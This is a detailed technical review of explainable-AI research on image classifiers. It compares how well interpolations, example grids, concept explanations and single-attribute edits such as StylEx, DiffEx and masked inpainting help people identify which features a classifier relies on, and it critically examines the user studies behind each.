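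The researchers put the most weight on a score they call gain. A simulated user who knows the right answers labels the counterfactual images, and the classifier trains on them. Gain is the share of the classifier's errors that this training removes, measured on real images that lack the misleading correlation. A meaningless edit doesn't improve the classifier, so it produces no gain. But gain measures whether the images are useful for retraining, which doesn't require a person to recognise anything in them. The researchers call for a study in which people judge the images without knowing which method made them.

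### Do the scores match human ratings?

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven standard scores with ratings from 167 people, who judged 85 counterfactuals for qualities such as plausibility, understandability and sufficient detail. Six scores had almost no correlation with the overall rating (below 0.1 in either direction). The seventh, which compares the distance to the predicted class with the distance to the nearest other class, had a correlation of 0.31. Combining several scores didn't reliably help.

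Preferences also varied between datasets: people were more satisfied with explanations for mushrooms when fewer features changed, but tended to prefer more comprehensive explanations for obesity levels. The study had only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, so it could reliably detect only strong relationships within each one.

However, all three datasets are tabular, with entries such as the smell of a mushroom or a patient's blood pressure. The 30 scenarios that 206 people rated in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) are also tabular. Neither study tests FID, LPIPS or any other image-specific score. The participants in the study by Liedeker and colleagues also saw every changed feature named and highlighted, whereas someone looking at a row of images has to notice the changes first. Satisfaction with an explanation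 is also different from knowing what the classifier uses. To measure that knowledge, researchers have to ask people which attributes are relevant and check their answers against a known truth.

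## A controlled user experiment: interpolations against a grid of example images

Sixt and colleagues (ICLR 2022) ran a study with 240 people to directly test their prediction that interpolations would outperform the example grid. Each person saw one of three displays and judged which attributes the classifier uses to distinguish two kinds of animal, Peeky and Stretchy. Overall scores for interpolations and the grid were too close to tell apart, but people made different mistakes with these two displays.

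### One classifier, three displays

The group had first tested INN interpolations on photographs of celebrities. *User-Centred Evaluations in Computer Vision*, a 2025 dissertation by Schüßler (spelled Schuessler in the papers), one of the study's two lead authors, reports that participants' existing knowledge of faces influenced their reasoning and that the paper on that test did not pass peer review. Nobody has prior beliefs about Peekies and Stretchies, so everything participants know about them comes from the study.

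All three displays explain the same network, so differences between the groups can't come from differences between classifiers. The network is an INN built on the Glow design, with 687 layers and 261 million parameters, and it classified 96.7% of the test images correctly.

The first display is the grid of 50 ordinary images described earlier. Each of its five columns covers a fifth of the logit values. The images in a row are related only by their position.

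The second display has the same layout, but each row is an interpolation. The network changes one animal step by step so that the row's five pictures match the scores of the five columns. The original image is the starting point but is not shown, so participants saw only generated pictures. The researchers used 50 images in each display to make the comparison fair, but the grid shows 50 different animals, while the interpolations show ten animals in five versions each.

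The third display is a concept explanation. Sixt and colleagues took the network's activations at layer 342, about halfway through, where the network still divides the picture into an 8 by 8 grid of regions. They broke the activations down into ten recurring patterns and kept the five that correlated most strongly with the logit. Each pattern filled two rows of five example images, with the matching regions highlighted. Even the selected patterns correlated with the logit at only 0.21 to 0.34, so the best of them accounted for about 12% of its variation.

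### Five questions with two possible answers

Participants answered the question "How relevant is <attribute> for the system?" for five attributes: the position of the legs, the animal's colour, the background, the shape of the blocks, and posture (rotation or bending). They could choose only "relevant" or "irrelevant", and had to justify each choice in a full sentence. By the measure described earlier, the legs, colour and shape are relevant, and the background and posture are not. A participant's score is the share of correct answers, so each question is worth 20 percentage points.

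Participants could instead have predicted the classifier's answers to new images, but that would have required knowing both which attributes matter and how the network combines them. Schüßler notes that when people do badly at such a task, one can't tell which of the two they struggled with. Asking whether the network is good enough to use doesn't work well either, since people in pilot studies approved networks they knew were biased.

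The chosen task has its own weakness, because the questions name the attributes and someone asked to rate the background will look at it. A developer with a puzzling classifier has no such list and must first think of the background. The study therefore measures whether people can judge an attribute that has been pointed out to them, which is easier than discovering it.

The participants came from Prolific, an online platform that recruits people for studies. They were fluent in English, held an academic degree and had an approval rate of at least 90% for earlier work on the platform. They earned £11.45 an hour on average, including a bonus of 40 pence for each correct answer. Before the questions, they watched three narrated videos, each under four minutes long, about the two animals, machine learning and their own display. The videos used idealised displays with other biases, so they did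 not reveal the answers. Anyone who failed the same comprehension test twice had to leave the study.

Sixt's group preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses, exclusion rules and main statistical tests before collecting data, so they couldn't pick whichever analysis favoured their method.

### Does the grid leave room for improvement?

The researchers first tested the grid alone to check whether it left room for another display to do better. They showed it to 50 people and kept 43 after checking the written answers. The legs were easy to identify (86.0% correct), and 74.4% recognised that block shape mattered. Only 48.8% recognised the colour bias, close to the 50% expected by chance. Participants correctly dismissed the background in 86.0% of cases and posture in 72.1%.

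Colour was significantly harder to identify than the legs (P < 0.0001), according to a McNemar test, which compares two answers from the same people. The difference between shape and the legs was not significant (P = 0.30). The researchers had planned one-sided tests, which look for a difference in one direction only, but reported the stricter two-sided ones.

The low score for colour is consistent with the group's earlier trial of a larger grid. This left room for a better display to improve scores, mainly for colour.

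### The main result

For the main study, the researchers recruited new people and assigned them at random to the three displays, 80 to each. They kept 192 of the 240. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Attribute | Correct answer | Interpolations (62 people) | Example grid (71) | Concepts (59) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | Relevant | 100.0 | 85.9 | 45.8 |
| Colour | Relevant | 82.3 | 59.2 | 32.2 |
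| Block shape | Relevant | 90.3 | 93.0 | 32.2 |
| Background | Irrelevant | 79.0 | 95.8 | 18.6 |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 71.0 | 70.4 | 32.2 |
| Overall | | 84.5 | 80.8 | 32.2 |

(The text of the paper gives 31.7% for concepts, where its table gives 32.2%. The five attribute scores average 32.2%, so the table is at least consistent with itself.)

Concepts did far worse than the grid (P < 0.001). Interpolations and the grid differed by an average of 3.7 points, which is equivalent to about one person in five getting one more question right. This difference was not significant (P = 0.441), and its effect size r was 0.091, where 0 means no difference and 0.1 conventionally counts as small.

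The study found no significant difference between the two displays, but its data are compatible with a useful difference as well as with none. Treating each person's five answers as independent, a rough 95% confidence interval for the advantage of interpolations runs from −2 to 9 percentage points. At the upper end, interpolations would lead to almost half a correct answer more per person, out of five. To show that the displays are equally good, researchers would have to decide in advance which differences are too small to matter, then collect enough data to rule out larger ones. With a limit of 5 percentage points, that would take roughly 180 people per display, nearly three times as many as the study had.

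Scores also varied between the two runs with the grid, averaging 73.4% in the first study and 80.8% in the second. That gap is twice as large as the one between interpolations and the grid, even though both runs used the same type of display and the same questions. The score for shape rose from 74.4% to 93.0%. The two samples were recruited separately, so the participants may have differed, whereas random assignment should have balanced the groups within the main study.

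### Who dropped out

The balance is less certain after the exclusions. The software first removed and replaced 145 people who withdrew, skipped a video, failed a comprehension test twice or ran out of time. Two annotators then read the written answers of the 240 who had finished and removed 48 people who had copied and pasted them or seriously misunderstood the task. The 192 people in the analysis are about half of the 385 who took part in some form. The results describe people who understood the instructions well, which probably favours every display.

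The annotators removed 9 of the 80 people who had seen the grid, 18 of those who had seen interpolations and 21 of those who had seen concepts. Removing people whom a display confused makes that display look better than it is. The preregistration allowed such exclusions, but they involve judgement. The annotators' agreement was 0.643 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and a written answer often reveals which display its writer saw.

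These exclusions could account for the entire advantage of interpolations. If everyone the annotators removed had scored 50%, as if by guessing, including them would bring the average to about 77% for both interpolations and the grid. Nobody knows what they would have scored, but 50% is plausible for people who misunderstood the task. The 3.7-point difference is therefore weak evidence for interpolations, even before considering chance.

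### What interpolations gained and lost

The totals combine gains on some attributes with losses on others. On the three relevant attributes, people with interpolations answered correctly 90.9% of the time on average, compared with 79.4% for people with the grid. On the two irrelevant attributes, people with interpolations averaged 75.0%, compared with 83.1% for people with the grid.

A display could produce this pattern just by making people say "relevant" more often, but the answers for individual attributes suggest that participants were responding to what they saw in the rows. Someone who called all five attributes relevant would score 60% without looking at the pictures. People with interpolations did give that answer more often, to 65% of the questions compared with 54% for the grid. A general tendency to say "relevant" should affect every attribute, however, and the increase was limited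 to the legs, the colour and the background. The two groups called posture relevant almost equally often (29.0% and 29.6%), and people with interpolations called shape relevant slightly less often.

The overall score also depends on which attributes the researchers asked about. Three were relevant and two were irrelevant, which favors a display that is good at revealing relevant attributes. If both kinds counted equally, the gap would shrink from 3.7 points to 1.7. If fewer than about two in five of the attributes were relevant, the grid would score higher, provided people judged the additional irrelevant attributes about as well as these two. This is a serious concern outside the experiment, because most attributes of a photograph are probably irrelevant to any given classifier.

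The comparisons of single attributes were not preregistered. After correction for the number of tests, interpolations had a significant advantage on the legs (P < 0.001) and colour (P = 0.033) and a significant disadvantage on the background (P = 0.033). There was no difference on shape or posture. The correction guards against chance findings from running many tests, but the comparisons were still unplanned, so a new study should confirm the results. The reported P value for the legs also looks too low. Ten of the 71 people with the grid got the legs wrong, compared with none of the 62 with interpolations. Fisher's exact test on these counts gives a P of about 0.002 before any correction, which is still good evidence of a difference.

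### How participants reasoned

The task was hard, and 71 participants wrote that they were unsure of their answers. The explanations they gave help account for the scores.

Ten people with the grid called the legs irrelevant, even though leg position distinguishes the two animals. The column labels may partly explain this. Many people with the grid (51) used the classifier's certainty in their reasoning, and looked mainly at the two outer columns and the "unsure" column. Some of them then found an animal with an obvious leg position under "unsure", which confused 14 participants. Colour, shape and posture also affect the logit, so an animal with clearly outward legs can still score near zero. A row of interpolated images avoids this confusion because the legs visibly move as the score changes.

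Many participants in all three groups expected a relevant attribute to hold in every image. One person with the grid argued that if colour mattered, all Peekies would have one colour and all Stretchies another. Most people who reasoned like this missed the colour bias, because colour only tends to differ between the classes in this dataset, and many Stretchies are blue. Others allowed for exceptions. A participant with interpolations wrote that Peeky is "more likely to be blue in colour", though not always, and concluded that colour might still help the classifier.

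Interpolations require less of this kind of statistical thinking because they show a single animal getting redder from one picture to the next. This is probably why colour improved the most of any attribute, by 23 points.

The people who saw interpolations expected a relevant attribute to show up every time, and this misled some of them about the background. In their written answers, 29 said that the background did not change and was therefore irrelevant. Another 21 noticed a change. Nine of them thought it was too slight to matter, but 12 concluded that the background was relevant, and they gave nearly all of the group's 13 wrong answers about it. One of the 12 explained that the background's colour "changes in every case", if only subtly, which the observer network's measurements confirm.

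Only 3 of the 71 people with the grid made this mistake. Backgrounds of every colour appear in every column of a grid, so users can easily see that background colour is unrelated to the score. The same variety also hides a weak colour bias. An interpolation removes the variety, so users tend to think any small change that remains is deliberate.

The 12 people were wrong by the study's definition, because changing the background doesn't consistently favour either animal. But it does shift the logit and occasionally flips the predicted class. Schüßler concedes that every feature is marginally relevant to the network and can cause slight changes in the picture. With only two possible answers, participants could not say that the background matters a little and the legs matter a lot. A rating scale would have shown whether the 12 had been seriously misled or had just noticed a small effect.

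### Which kinds of isolation the study tested

The questions mainly test isolation in the first sense, which is telling relevant attributes from irrelevant ones. The results were mixed, as interpolations made two relevant attributes easier to recognise but one irrelevant attribute harder to dismiss.

The results for posture suggest that interpolations did not help people separate attributes that share the same pixels. An animal's colour, block shape and posture all appear in the same part of the picture, and only posture is irrelevant. Of the people with interpolations, 29% called posture relevant, almost exactly the same share as with the grid. The rows of interpolations do tilt the animals a little, which may have misled some participants, as the background did.

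The study can't show whether people could separate one relevant attribute from another. Legs, colour and shape changed together in the rows, so a participant who noticed all three changes could correctly answer "relevant" for each. Participants didn't have to say which attribute mattered most, or whether the classifier would respond to a change in colour alone. The measurements of the rows suggest that people could have wrongly ranked shape above colour and still got a perfect score.

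### Why concepts did so badly

As Sixt and colleagues had predicted, overlapping attributes caused problems. One participant pointed out that the animal's colour, shape or rotation could be the reason when only the animal lights up. Another expected the legs and the ends of the spine to light up if leg position mattered, but found that the highlights always covered at least the whole animal. Thirty-eight participants expected the display to highlight a relevant feature completely and consistently, a common problem with concepts. People in this group also often counted how many times they had seen evidence for a feature.

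Overlapping attributes explain why people might be confused, but confused people who guess should score about 50%. The concepts group scored 32.2%, so their answers were systematically wrong. They called the relevant attributes relevant only 37% of the time and the irrelevant ones 75% of the time. Colour and shape were each called relevant by 32% of people and posture by 68%, whereas overlap alone should have led people to judge all three alike.

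The reason may be that the patterns correlate only weakly with the logit. A pattern at layer 342 might respond mainly to the direction in which an animal faces. The display would then show several animals in similar poses, and a sensible viewer would conclude that posture affects the classification. The middle of the network would indeed respond to posture, but posture would have little effect on the network's decisions. The study did not test this explanation.

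The result also concerns one method under unusual conditions. Its developers designed it for conventional networks, using a technique that works only with activations that are never negative. An INN's activations can be negative, so Sixt's group had to replace that technique with a more general one. The method might work better on the type of classifier it was made for, or with patterns from a later layer.

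Schüßler regards an experiment in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) as a partial replication. Its 125 participants tried to predict which of four labels a classifier would assign to an image, using either example images or lists of up to 32 concepts. They did about equally well with both but took longer with concepts. This agrees with the finding that concepts don't beat examples, but not with the finding that they are much worse. The concepts also differed in that people had defined them in advance, and participants had to pick out the ones present in the image instead of interpreting highlighted regions. The experiment did not include interpolations, so it neither supports nor weakens the main comparison.

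### How far the result reaches

Sixt's group note that they tested only one dataset with one combination of biases, and that other biases might be more or less noticeable. They add that they did not try to find the best layout for each method, and that the binary answers give little information about what participants found difficult. The study also used only one trained network. They preregistered a comparison of participants by their experience with machine learning, but the published paper does not report it, so it is unclear whether experts would have read the rows differently.

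The comparison depends a good deal on the quality of this particular INN. The background accounted for most of what interpolations lost. If a better network kept the background constant, and people then judged the background as well as they did with the grid, the average for interpolations would rise from 84.5% to 87.9%. Interpolations from a network that introduced more irrelevant changes could easily do worse than the grid.

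The study used invented animals, so its results may not apply to photographs. The paper argues that the animals capture a difficulty of real images, attributes that overlap in space, and that a method which does poorly on them would probably also do poorly on photographs with this property. This is a reasonable argument against the concept explanations as tested here. But a method that succeeds on simple animals may still fail on photographs, where more attributes are correlated and clean pictures are harder to produce with INNs. The grid would also be less effective, since a weak tendency is harder to spot among photographs that differ in many ways. The study does not show which display would be affected more.

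The two lead authors have since assessed the result in their dissertations. Sixt (2024) calls it "only a partial improvement" over the baseline. Schüßler concludes that example images should be treated as more than a baseline. This is sound advice for practitioners who don't already have an INN, since example images work with any classifier and, in this study, helped people about as much as a specially trained INN.

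Schüßler also writes that INN interpolations calculate relevance accurately but fail to communicate it to users, which seems too harsh. Everyone who saw the rows recognised that the legs were relevant, and many more people recognised the relevance of colour from the rows than from the grid. But about a fifth of the viewers did not learn from the rows that a visible change can be too small to matter. Printing how much each attribute changes might help, where an observer network is available to measure it.

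Since the two displays led to different mistakes, it would also make sense to show people both. A viewer could use the rows to find candidates such as colour and the background, and then check in the grid whether the background differs between the columns. No group in the study saw both displays, so nobody knows whether people would combine them like this or be overwhelmed by 100 pictures. Testing this would be fairly cheap. Sixt and colleagues published their images, network, videos and questionnaire, and estimate that comparing one new display with the grid would cost about £1,400.

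## Methods that change one feature at a time, and user tests of them

Sixt and colleagues showed participants rows of images in which the relevant attributes all changed together. To separate the attributes, a method can change one, keep the rest of the image the same and record how the classifier's score changes. This requires defining what counts as one attribute, which some methods leave to a generative model, some to a language model and some to the user.

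### Attributes that a generator finds

Lang and colleagues' *Explaining in Style* introduces StylEx, which builds on StyleGAN2, a GAN that generates images from a long list of numbers called style coordinates. Changing one coordinate often changes a single visible property, such as whether a person wears glasses. An ordinary GAN trains without the classifier, so it may leave out fine details that the classifier relies on. StylEx therefore uses the classifier when training the GAN. An encoder compresses a photograph into a code, and the generator has to reproduce the photograph from this code and the classifier's output. An extra loss penalises the generator if the classifier scores the reproduction differently from the original.

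A search called AttFind then looks for the coordinates that most affect the classifier's output. To explain the class "dog", it takes images that the classifier doesn't label as dogs, raises and lowers each coordinate in turn, and records how the logit for "dog" changes. It selects the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect, sets aside the images on which this change had a large effect, and repeats the search on the rest. It discards any coordinate that raises the average logit in both directions. This keeps the explanations simple, but it would hide the role of pupil size if both very large and very small pupils raised the logit.

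The user gets a separate picture for each attribute, with the classifier's score printed on it. For cats and dogs, the attributes included an open or closed mouth, the shape of the eyes, and pointed or dropped ears. These pictures can distinguish relevant attributes even where they share the same pixels, as long as each coordinate controls only one attribute. The training encourages this but can't guarantee it, because of the theorem of Locatello and colleagues.

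*DISSECT*, from the same year, extends the GAN of Singla and colleagues from one path across the class boundary to several, and the user chooses how many. During training, an additional network is given an image before and after a change and predicts which path produced the change. The generator is penalised when the prediction is wrong, which pushes the paths to produce different changes. The researchers tested it on a smile classifier they had trained on biased data, in which every smiling person had blond hair or a fringe. One path turned the hair blond and another added a fringe. A separate network could tell the two paths apart 95.0% of the time, compared with 18.7% for a version of Singla's method with several paths but no such penalty.

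But paths can be distinct without isolating a single attribute. If one path changed Peeky's legs and colour and another changed the legs and block shape, a network could easily tell them apart, even though each changes two attributes. The researchers left user tests to future work, and they warn that the method may not find every bias or produce paths that are meaningful to people.

### Attributes that a language model names

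StylEx needs a new GAN for each classifier, and a person has to work out what each coordinate does. Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2025), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, start from words instead. Their method, DiffEx, gives the language model GPT-4 a few images and asks for a list of attributes, ordered from broad to narrow ("beak", "beak colour", "yellow"). An image editor based on the diffusion model Stable Diffusion applies each attribute to a set of sample images, and the classifier scores the results. The influence of an attribute s is

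I(s) = |average score after edit s − average score before|

Trying every combination would take too long, so DiffEx starts with the broad groups, keeps the few with the most influence, and tries their subtypes. It keeps a subtype only if it has more influence than its parent. DiffEx can therefore show that a beard affects an age classifier and which styles of beard affect it most. It also showed that a collar makes a cat-or-dog classifier more likely to predict "dog". Kazimi's group suspects that collars were more common on dogs than on cats in the training data.

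The formula averages the scores before taking the difference, so effects in opposite directions cancel. Peeky's facing direction would therefore get an influence near zero, and Sixt and colleagues also measured an R² near zero for it.

A low influence can also mean that the edit failed. The supplement to *Explaining in Diffusion* shows cases in which the editor could not add a mole, a nose ring or large earlobes. If the picture hardly changes, neither does the score, and the attribute looks irrelevant. When an edit also changes other features, their influence is attributed to the named attribute. For example, the classifier might respond to a changed eye shape in an edit labelled "makeup".

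The most serious limit is that the explanation can only include attributes the language model lists. For faces, the published sample of categories covers the face, hair, eyebrows, mouth, eyelashes, nose, skin, accessories and makeup. It doesn't include the background, the lighting or a photographer's watermark. If a classifier relied on one of those, its explanation would be long and plausible but would leave that feature out. Kazimi and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may miss relevant attributes, especially in specialised fields. StylEx is more likely to find a feature nobody thought of, because it searches whatever its generator learned to vary.

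### Recognising a change and knowing that it matters

The user studies of StylEx and DiffEx mainly tested whether people could see what an edit had changed. But a person can correctly say "the glasses appeared" without learning whether glasses affect the classifier's output.

Lang's group ran two such tests. In one, users saw four short animations, each showing one attribute changing. The two on the left showed the same attribute, and the two on the right showed that attribute and a different one. Users had to pick the animation on the right that matched the left, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the other test, different users saw four animations of one coordinate and described the most prominent change in one to four words. All of them used the word "glasses" for the top coordinate of the age classifier. For every StylEx coordinate except one, all the descriptions had a word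 in common.

The researchers ran the same matching test on an earlier method, which picks the coordinates in an ordinary StyleGAN2 whose values differ most between the two classes. They also measured how often changing up to ten coordinates flipped the classifier's prediction.

| Classifier | Matched correctly: StylEx | Matched correctly: earlier method | Answer flipped: StylEx | Answer flipped: earlier method |
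|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a face | 96% | 78% | 83.2% | 14.3% |
| Age of a face | 98% | 85% | 93.9% | 16.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaf | 92% | 91% | 91.2% | 14.6% |
| Cat or dog | 93% | 65% | 25.0% | 1.0% |

In the row for leaves, people recognised the attributes of both methods equally well, but the earlier method's attributes rarely changed the classifier's answer. Recognition therefore isn't enough to evaluate a method, since the two would have seemed equally good on the matching test alone.

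Most of the difference for faces comes from the choice of coordinates. When Lang's group applied AttFind to an ordinary StyleGAN2, it still flipped the gender classifier's answer for 82.7% of the images. Coordinates chosen for their effect on the classifier therefore did far better than those chosen because they differ between the classes. This resembles the difference between following the weights and following the class averages. For leaves, training the generator with the classifier also mattered, as the share of images flipped fell from 91.2% to 58.2% without it. The low figure for cats and dogs reflects how different the animals look, and flipping 94% of those images took 40 coordinates.

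DiffEx reports two studies with participants from Prolific. In the first, 50 people compared original and edited pictures of faces and birds. For each pair, Kazimi and colleagues named the intended change, such as "beak colour", and asked how likely it was that the edited picture reflected it. They then asked how "disentangled" the edit was, meaning that it changed nothing else. Both scales ran from 1 to 5.

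| Question | Birds | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Does the picture reflect the intended change? | 3.39 | 3.66 |
| Did only the intended attribute change? | 3.16 | 3.20 |

Kazimi's group concludes that the edits kept unrelated changes to a minimum, but the ratings don't support this very well. They lie just above the middle of the scale, which is a mediocre result for a method meant to change one feature at a time.

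The second study had 35 participants and compared DiffEx with StylEx and Grad-CAM, the heatmap method. Participants saw an original picture of a bird, an edited picture and a third picture that illustrated the method. They then chose which of four attributes best described the feature highlighted in the third picture. On average, they chose correctly 88.4% of the time with DiffEx, 76.5% with StylEx and 53% with Grad-CAM. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

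Only the DiffEx pictures came with the name of the attribute, so participants could read the answer off the screen. The advantage of 12 percentage points over StylEx may therefore come entirely from the label. With the name shown, it is more surprising that almost 12% of the DiffEx answers were still wrong. The comparison was also unfair to Grad-CAM, because the correct answer was the attribute that the researchers had edited, while a heatmap marks the pixels that mattered to the classifier. If they edited the beak and the classifier relied on the wing, a good heatmap would highlight the wing and the participant would be marked wrong.

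None of these tasks required participants to identify what the classifier uses. A designer could partly address this by printing the change in the logit beside each picture, so that viewers could read how much the attribute matters from the number and would need the picture only to identify the attribute. People might still do no better than with a plain example grid. One could test this with Peeky and Stretchy by giving participants separate rows for the legs, colour, shape, background and posture, and asking the same five questions as Sixt and colleagues.

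### Fewer concepts or a smaller area

Another approach lets an edit change several things but limits how many or where. In the earlier example with 100 equally weighted features, the shortest step moved each feature by 0.1, too little to see. If only ten features may move, each has to move by 1 to have the same effect, and a viewer is more likely to notice that.

*CoLa-DCE* (Motzkus, Hellert and Schmid, 2024) applies this idea to the diffusion method of Farid and colleagues. It treats each channel of a chosen layer in the classifier as a concept. A channel is a set of units that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image. The method computes how strongly each channel would push the score towards the target class, then sets all but the k strongest to zero, so only those k guide the diffusion model. A mask can also limit each concept to the places where it has the most effect.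 The display shows the new picture, example images for each concept and a map of where each concept was expected to change. In one case, a network had mistaken a brambling for a junco, another small bird. The display suggested that the network was missing an orange chest, a slightly different feather pattern and a grey-blue head.

Limiting the number of concepts makes it harder to change the classifier's answer. With 20 concepts, the pictures for one network reached the target class 82.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% without the limit. With ten, they still reached it more than 75% of the time. In an example with water birds, the unrestricted method turned the bird around completely, while using only a few concepts produced finer changes to the bird. However, the total change in pixel values was about 12% larger with the limit.

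All the selected concepts still change in the same picture, so the method doesn't show what each contributes. A channel also doesn't have to match an attribute that a person would name, and Motzkus and colleagues expect a single visible change to affect several channels. They also lift the restriction for the last 50 steps of the diffusion process. They saw no change in the picture's meaning when they did this, but the classifier assigned more pictures to the target class. Some of the successes therefore depend on changes that viewers wouldn't notice, which is a problem for an explanation. *Concepts Guide and Explain Diffusion Visual Counterfactuals*, a shorter version by Motzkus and Schmid, adds that the method will probably do poorly on images unlike those the diffusion model was trained on. Neither paper includes a user study.

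Sobieski and colleagues limit the area instead. If R is a mask with the value 1 inside a chosen region and 0 outside it, the new image x′ has to satisfy

(1 − R) · x′ = (1 − R) · x

so every pixel outside the region keeps its original value. A generative model trained to fill in missing parts of images repaints the region, and the classifier guides it towards the target class. The region can come from a heatmap, from a program that outlines the object named in a text prompt, or from a user with a digital brush.

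Because only the region can change, any change in the score must come from something inside it, and a slight shift in the background can't mislead users. The constraint also separates attributes in different places. Sobieski's group changed a network's answer from "cat" to "tiger" by repainting only the paws, and again by repainting only the snout. But the constraint can't separate attributes that share the same pixels. Inside a mask around Peeky's body, the animal could still become both redder and rounder.

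A flip shows that the new content in a region was enough to change the network's answer, but not that the original answer depended on that region. In a test with arbitrary masks, the researchers took masks that covered 10% to 20% of the image, matched them with photographs at random and tried to change the network's answer between pairs of similar animals. They succeeded in 87.6% of cases for zebras and sorrel horses, 96.6% for cheetahs and cougars, and 96.9% for two breeds of cat. The network can't have based its original answers mainly on patches that were matched with the photographs at random. Nearly any patch of moderate size can change the answer if one can paint strong evidence for another class into it.

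### One named property in small steps

The closest thing to an interpolation that changes a single attribute comes from Penzel and Denzler, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*. They give an image editor an instruction, such as to darken a dog's fur, and slowly turn up its strength. The editor is a diffusion model. If e₀ is the noise it predicts without the instruction and e₁ the noise it predicts with it, the editor uses

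e₀ + s · (e₁ − e₀)

Raising s from 1 to 15 produces a row of pictures in which the fur gradually darkens. The classifier scores each picture, and the researchers average the absolute change in score per step.

The intermediate pictures matter when a prediction doesn't change steadily. Penzel and Denzler imagine an age classifier and a young person whose brown hair turns grey and then white. The predicted age might rise and then fall, because some young people dye their hair platinum blonde. If the probability of "old" went from 20% to 50%, 80%, 50% and back to 20%, comparing only the first and last pictures would show no effect, even though the average change between consecutive pictures, in either direction, is 30 percentage points. To check that this average isn't just noise, Penzel and Denzler shuffle the order of the results 10,000 times and compare the real score with the shuffled ones.

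One test of this method used three classifiers of cats and dogs. One was trained on animals of all colours, one only on dark cats and light dogs, and one only on light cats and dark dogs. Darkening the fur of a light-coloured dog changed the predictions of both biased classifiers but not of the unbiased one.

| Training data | Score for fur colour | Answer flipped | Score for background | Answer flipped |
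|---|---|---|---|---|
| All colours | 0.0099 | No | 0.00060 | No |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 0.0109 | Yes | 0.00006 | No |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 0.0110 | Yes | 0.00013 | No |

All six effects were statistically significant, including those of the background, but for the biased classifiers the background's effect was only about a hundredth of the fur's. Numbers like these would have helped the participants who saw the background shift slightly in an interpolation and concluded that it was relevant. But the fur scores barely distinguish the unbiased classifier from the biased ones, so it is necessary to look at the answers too. The difference was clearer when the researchers lightened the fur of all the dark cats in the test set. The average score was then 0.0015 for the unbiased classifier, and 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased ones.

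Editing an image by instruction can, in principle, achieve all three kinds of isolation. For example, an instruction can change an animal's fur colour but not its shape, even though both occupy the same pixels. This works only if the editor makes just the requested change, so someone has to check the edited images. The method also tests only the features that the user chooses to change, so darkening the fur would not reveal that a classifier relies on collars.

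The same procedure works as a form of interactive editing. A user who suspects that collars affect the classifier's score can add a collar to several cats and see whether the score changes. The user can make the changed images with a generative model, edit the pictures by hand, or photograph the same scene again with one thing altered. Users who make the change themselves don't have to guess what changed, which was the problem in the StylEx and DiffEx studies.

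Interactive editing can also reveal effects that users didn't expect. Using the brush, Sobieski's group found that turning one of two cucumbers into a zucchini was enough to change the network's prediction for the whole picture. But people tend to test the hypotheses they already favour. A user who adds a collar, sees the score rise and stops there hasn't ruled out that a scarf or a piece of string would raise it too.

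### When neither change works alone

Changing one attribute at a time can miss attributes that change the predicted class only in combination, a weakness that ordinary interpolations don't share. Suppose an age classifier gives a face a logit of −3 for "young", and new lip colour and eye makeup each add 2. Either change alone raises the logit to −1, so the prediction stays "old". Both together raise it to 1, and the prediction becomes "young". Someone who tested each change separately and looked only at the predicted class would conclude that both attributes are irrelevant.

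The logit shows the two contributions correctly, since each change adds 2. Probabilities can misleadingly suggest an interaction. The probability of "young" rises from 5% to 27% with either change alone, but to 73% with both. The joint increase of 68 percentage points is much larger than twice 22, although the classifier just adds the two contributions. Kazimi and colleagues report that lip colour and eye makeup each had little effect on their age classifier but a large effect together, and take this as a sign of interaction. The scores on their pictures lie between 0 and 1, so at least part of the effect could come from converting logits into probabilities.

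In other cases even the logit doesn't help. One of the test classifiers in *DISSECT* takes an image of a coloured object on a coloured floor and outputs "yes" if the object is red or the floor is cyan. If its logit is 2 for "yes" and −2 for "no", an image with both colours has a logit of 2, and changing only one of the colours leaves it at 2.

| Object | Floor | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Cyan | 2 |
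| Blue | Cyan | 2 |
| Red | Grey | 2 |
| Blue | Grey | −2 |

Changing only the object or only the floor has no effect, so a careful user who tested one attribute at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though the classifier uses only these two. Restricting edits to a masked region fails in the same way, because repainting the object can't change the classifier's answer while the floor stays cyan. Sobieski and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations don't reveal how different objects in an image interact.

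Starting from the last row of the table solves the problem, since either change alone then flips the answer. A classifier that requires a red object *and* a cyan floor has the opposite pattern, so neither change alone flips its answer from that row. It therefore helps to test edits in both directions and on many different images.

Testing pairs of attributes would catch both cases, but it takes much more computation. StylEx can search for a set of changes that together flip the classifier's answer. In one example, three edits to a sick leaf did this, although each had only a small effect. StylEx builds the set by adding the most influential change at each step, which works when small effects add up. With the red object on the cyan floor, no single change has any effect, so the search has no basis for choosing the first one. DiffEx drops attributes with little influence early on, so it may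 never try them together. Testing every pair of 200 attributes would mean testing 19,900 pairs. DiffEx needs about 16 minutes to make the edits for 200 attributes, so at the same speed the pairs would take about 27 hours. Some attributes may also matter only in combinations of three, which testing pairs would miss.

An interpolation that changes everything at once would turn the object blue and the floor grey, and the classifier's answer would change. The viewer would at least see both colours change, which is a good reason to look at a row of interpolated images first and then use single edits, including some that undo one of the row's changes.

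### Changing only what the classifier ignores

*Alterfactual Explanations* (Mertes, Karle and colleagues, 2022) proposes explanations that change an input's irrelevant features as much as possible while keeping the classifier's answer the same. The user sees which features can change without affecting the answer and infers that the others matter. In the paper's user study, these explanations significantly improved participants' understanding of an AI system and conveyed different aspects of its reasoning than counterfactuals did.

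*Relevant Irrelevance* (2024) brought the method to image classifiers by training a GAN to produce such pictures. For a classifier that checks whether people wear a face mask correctly, the GAN changed everything in the picture except the mask. The user study compared counterfactuals, alterfactuals, a combination of both, and a control, and measured understanding of relevant and irrelevant features separately. Separate measures are sensible because interpolations helped people judge the legs and colour of Peeky and Stretchy but made them worse at judging the background.

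For those animals, an alterfactual might show the same Peeky in a different posture against a very different background, with an unchanged score. This should make it much easier to dismiss the background than a row where the background barely changes. However, it helps only with the first kind of isolation. Legs, colour and shape would all stay the same, so the viewer would not learn how they differ in importance.

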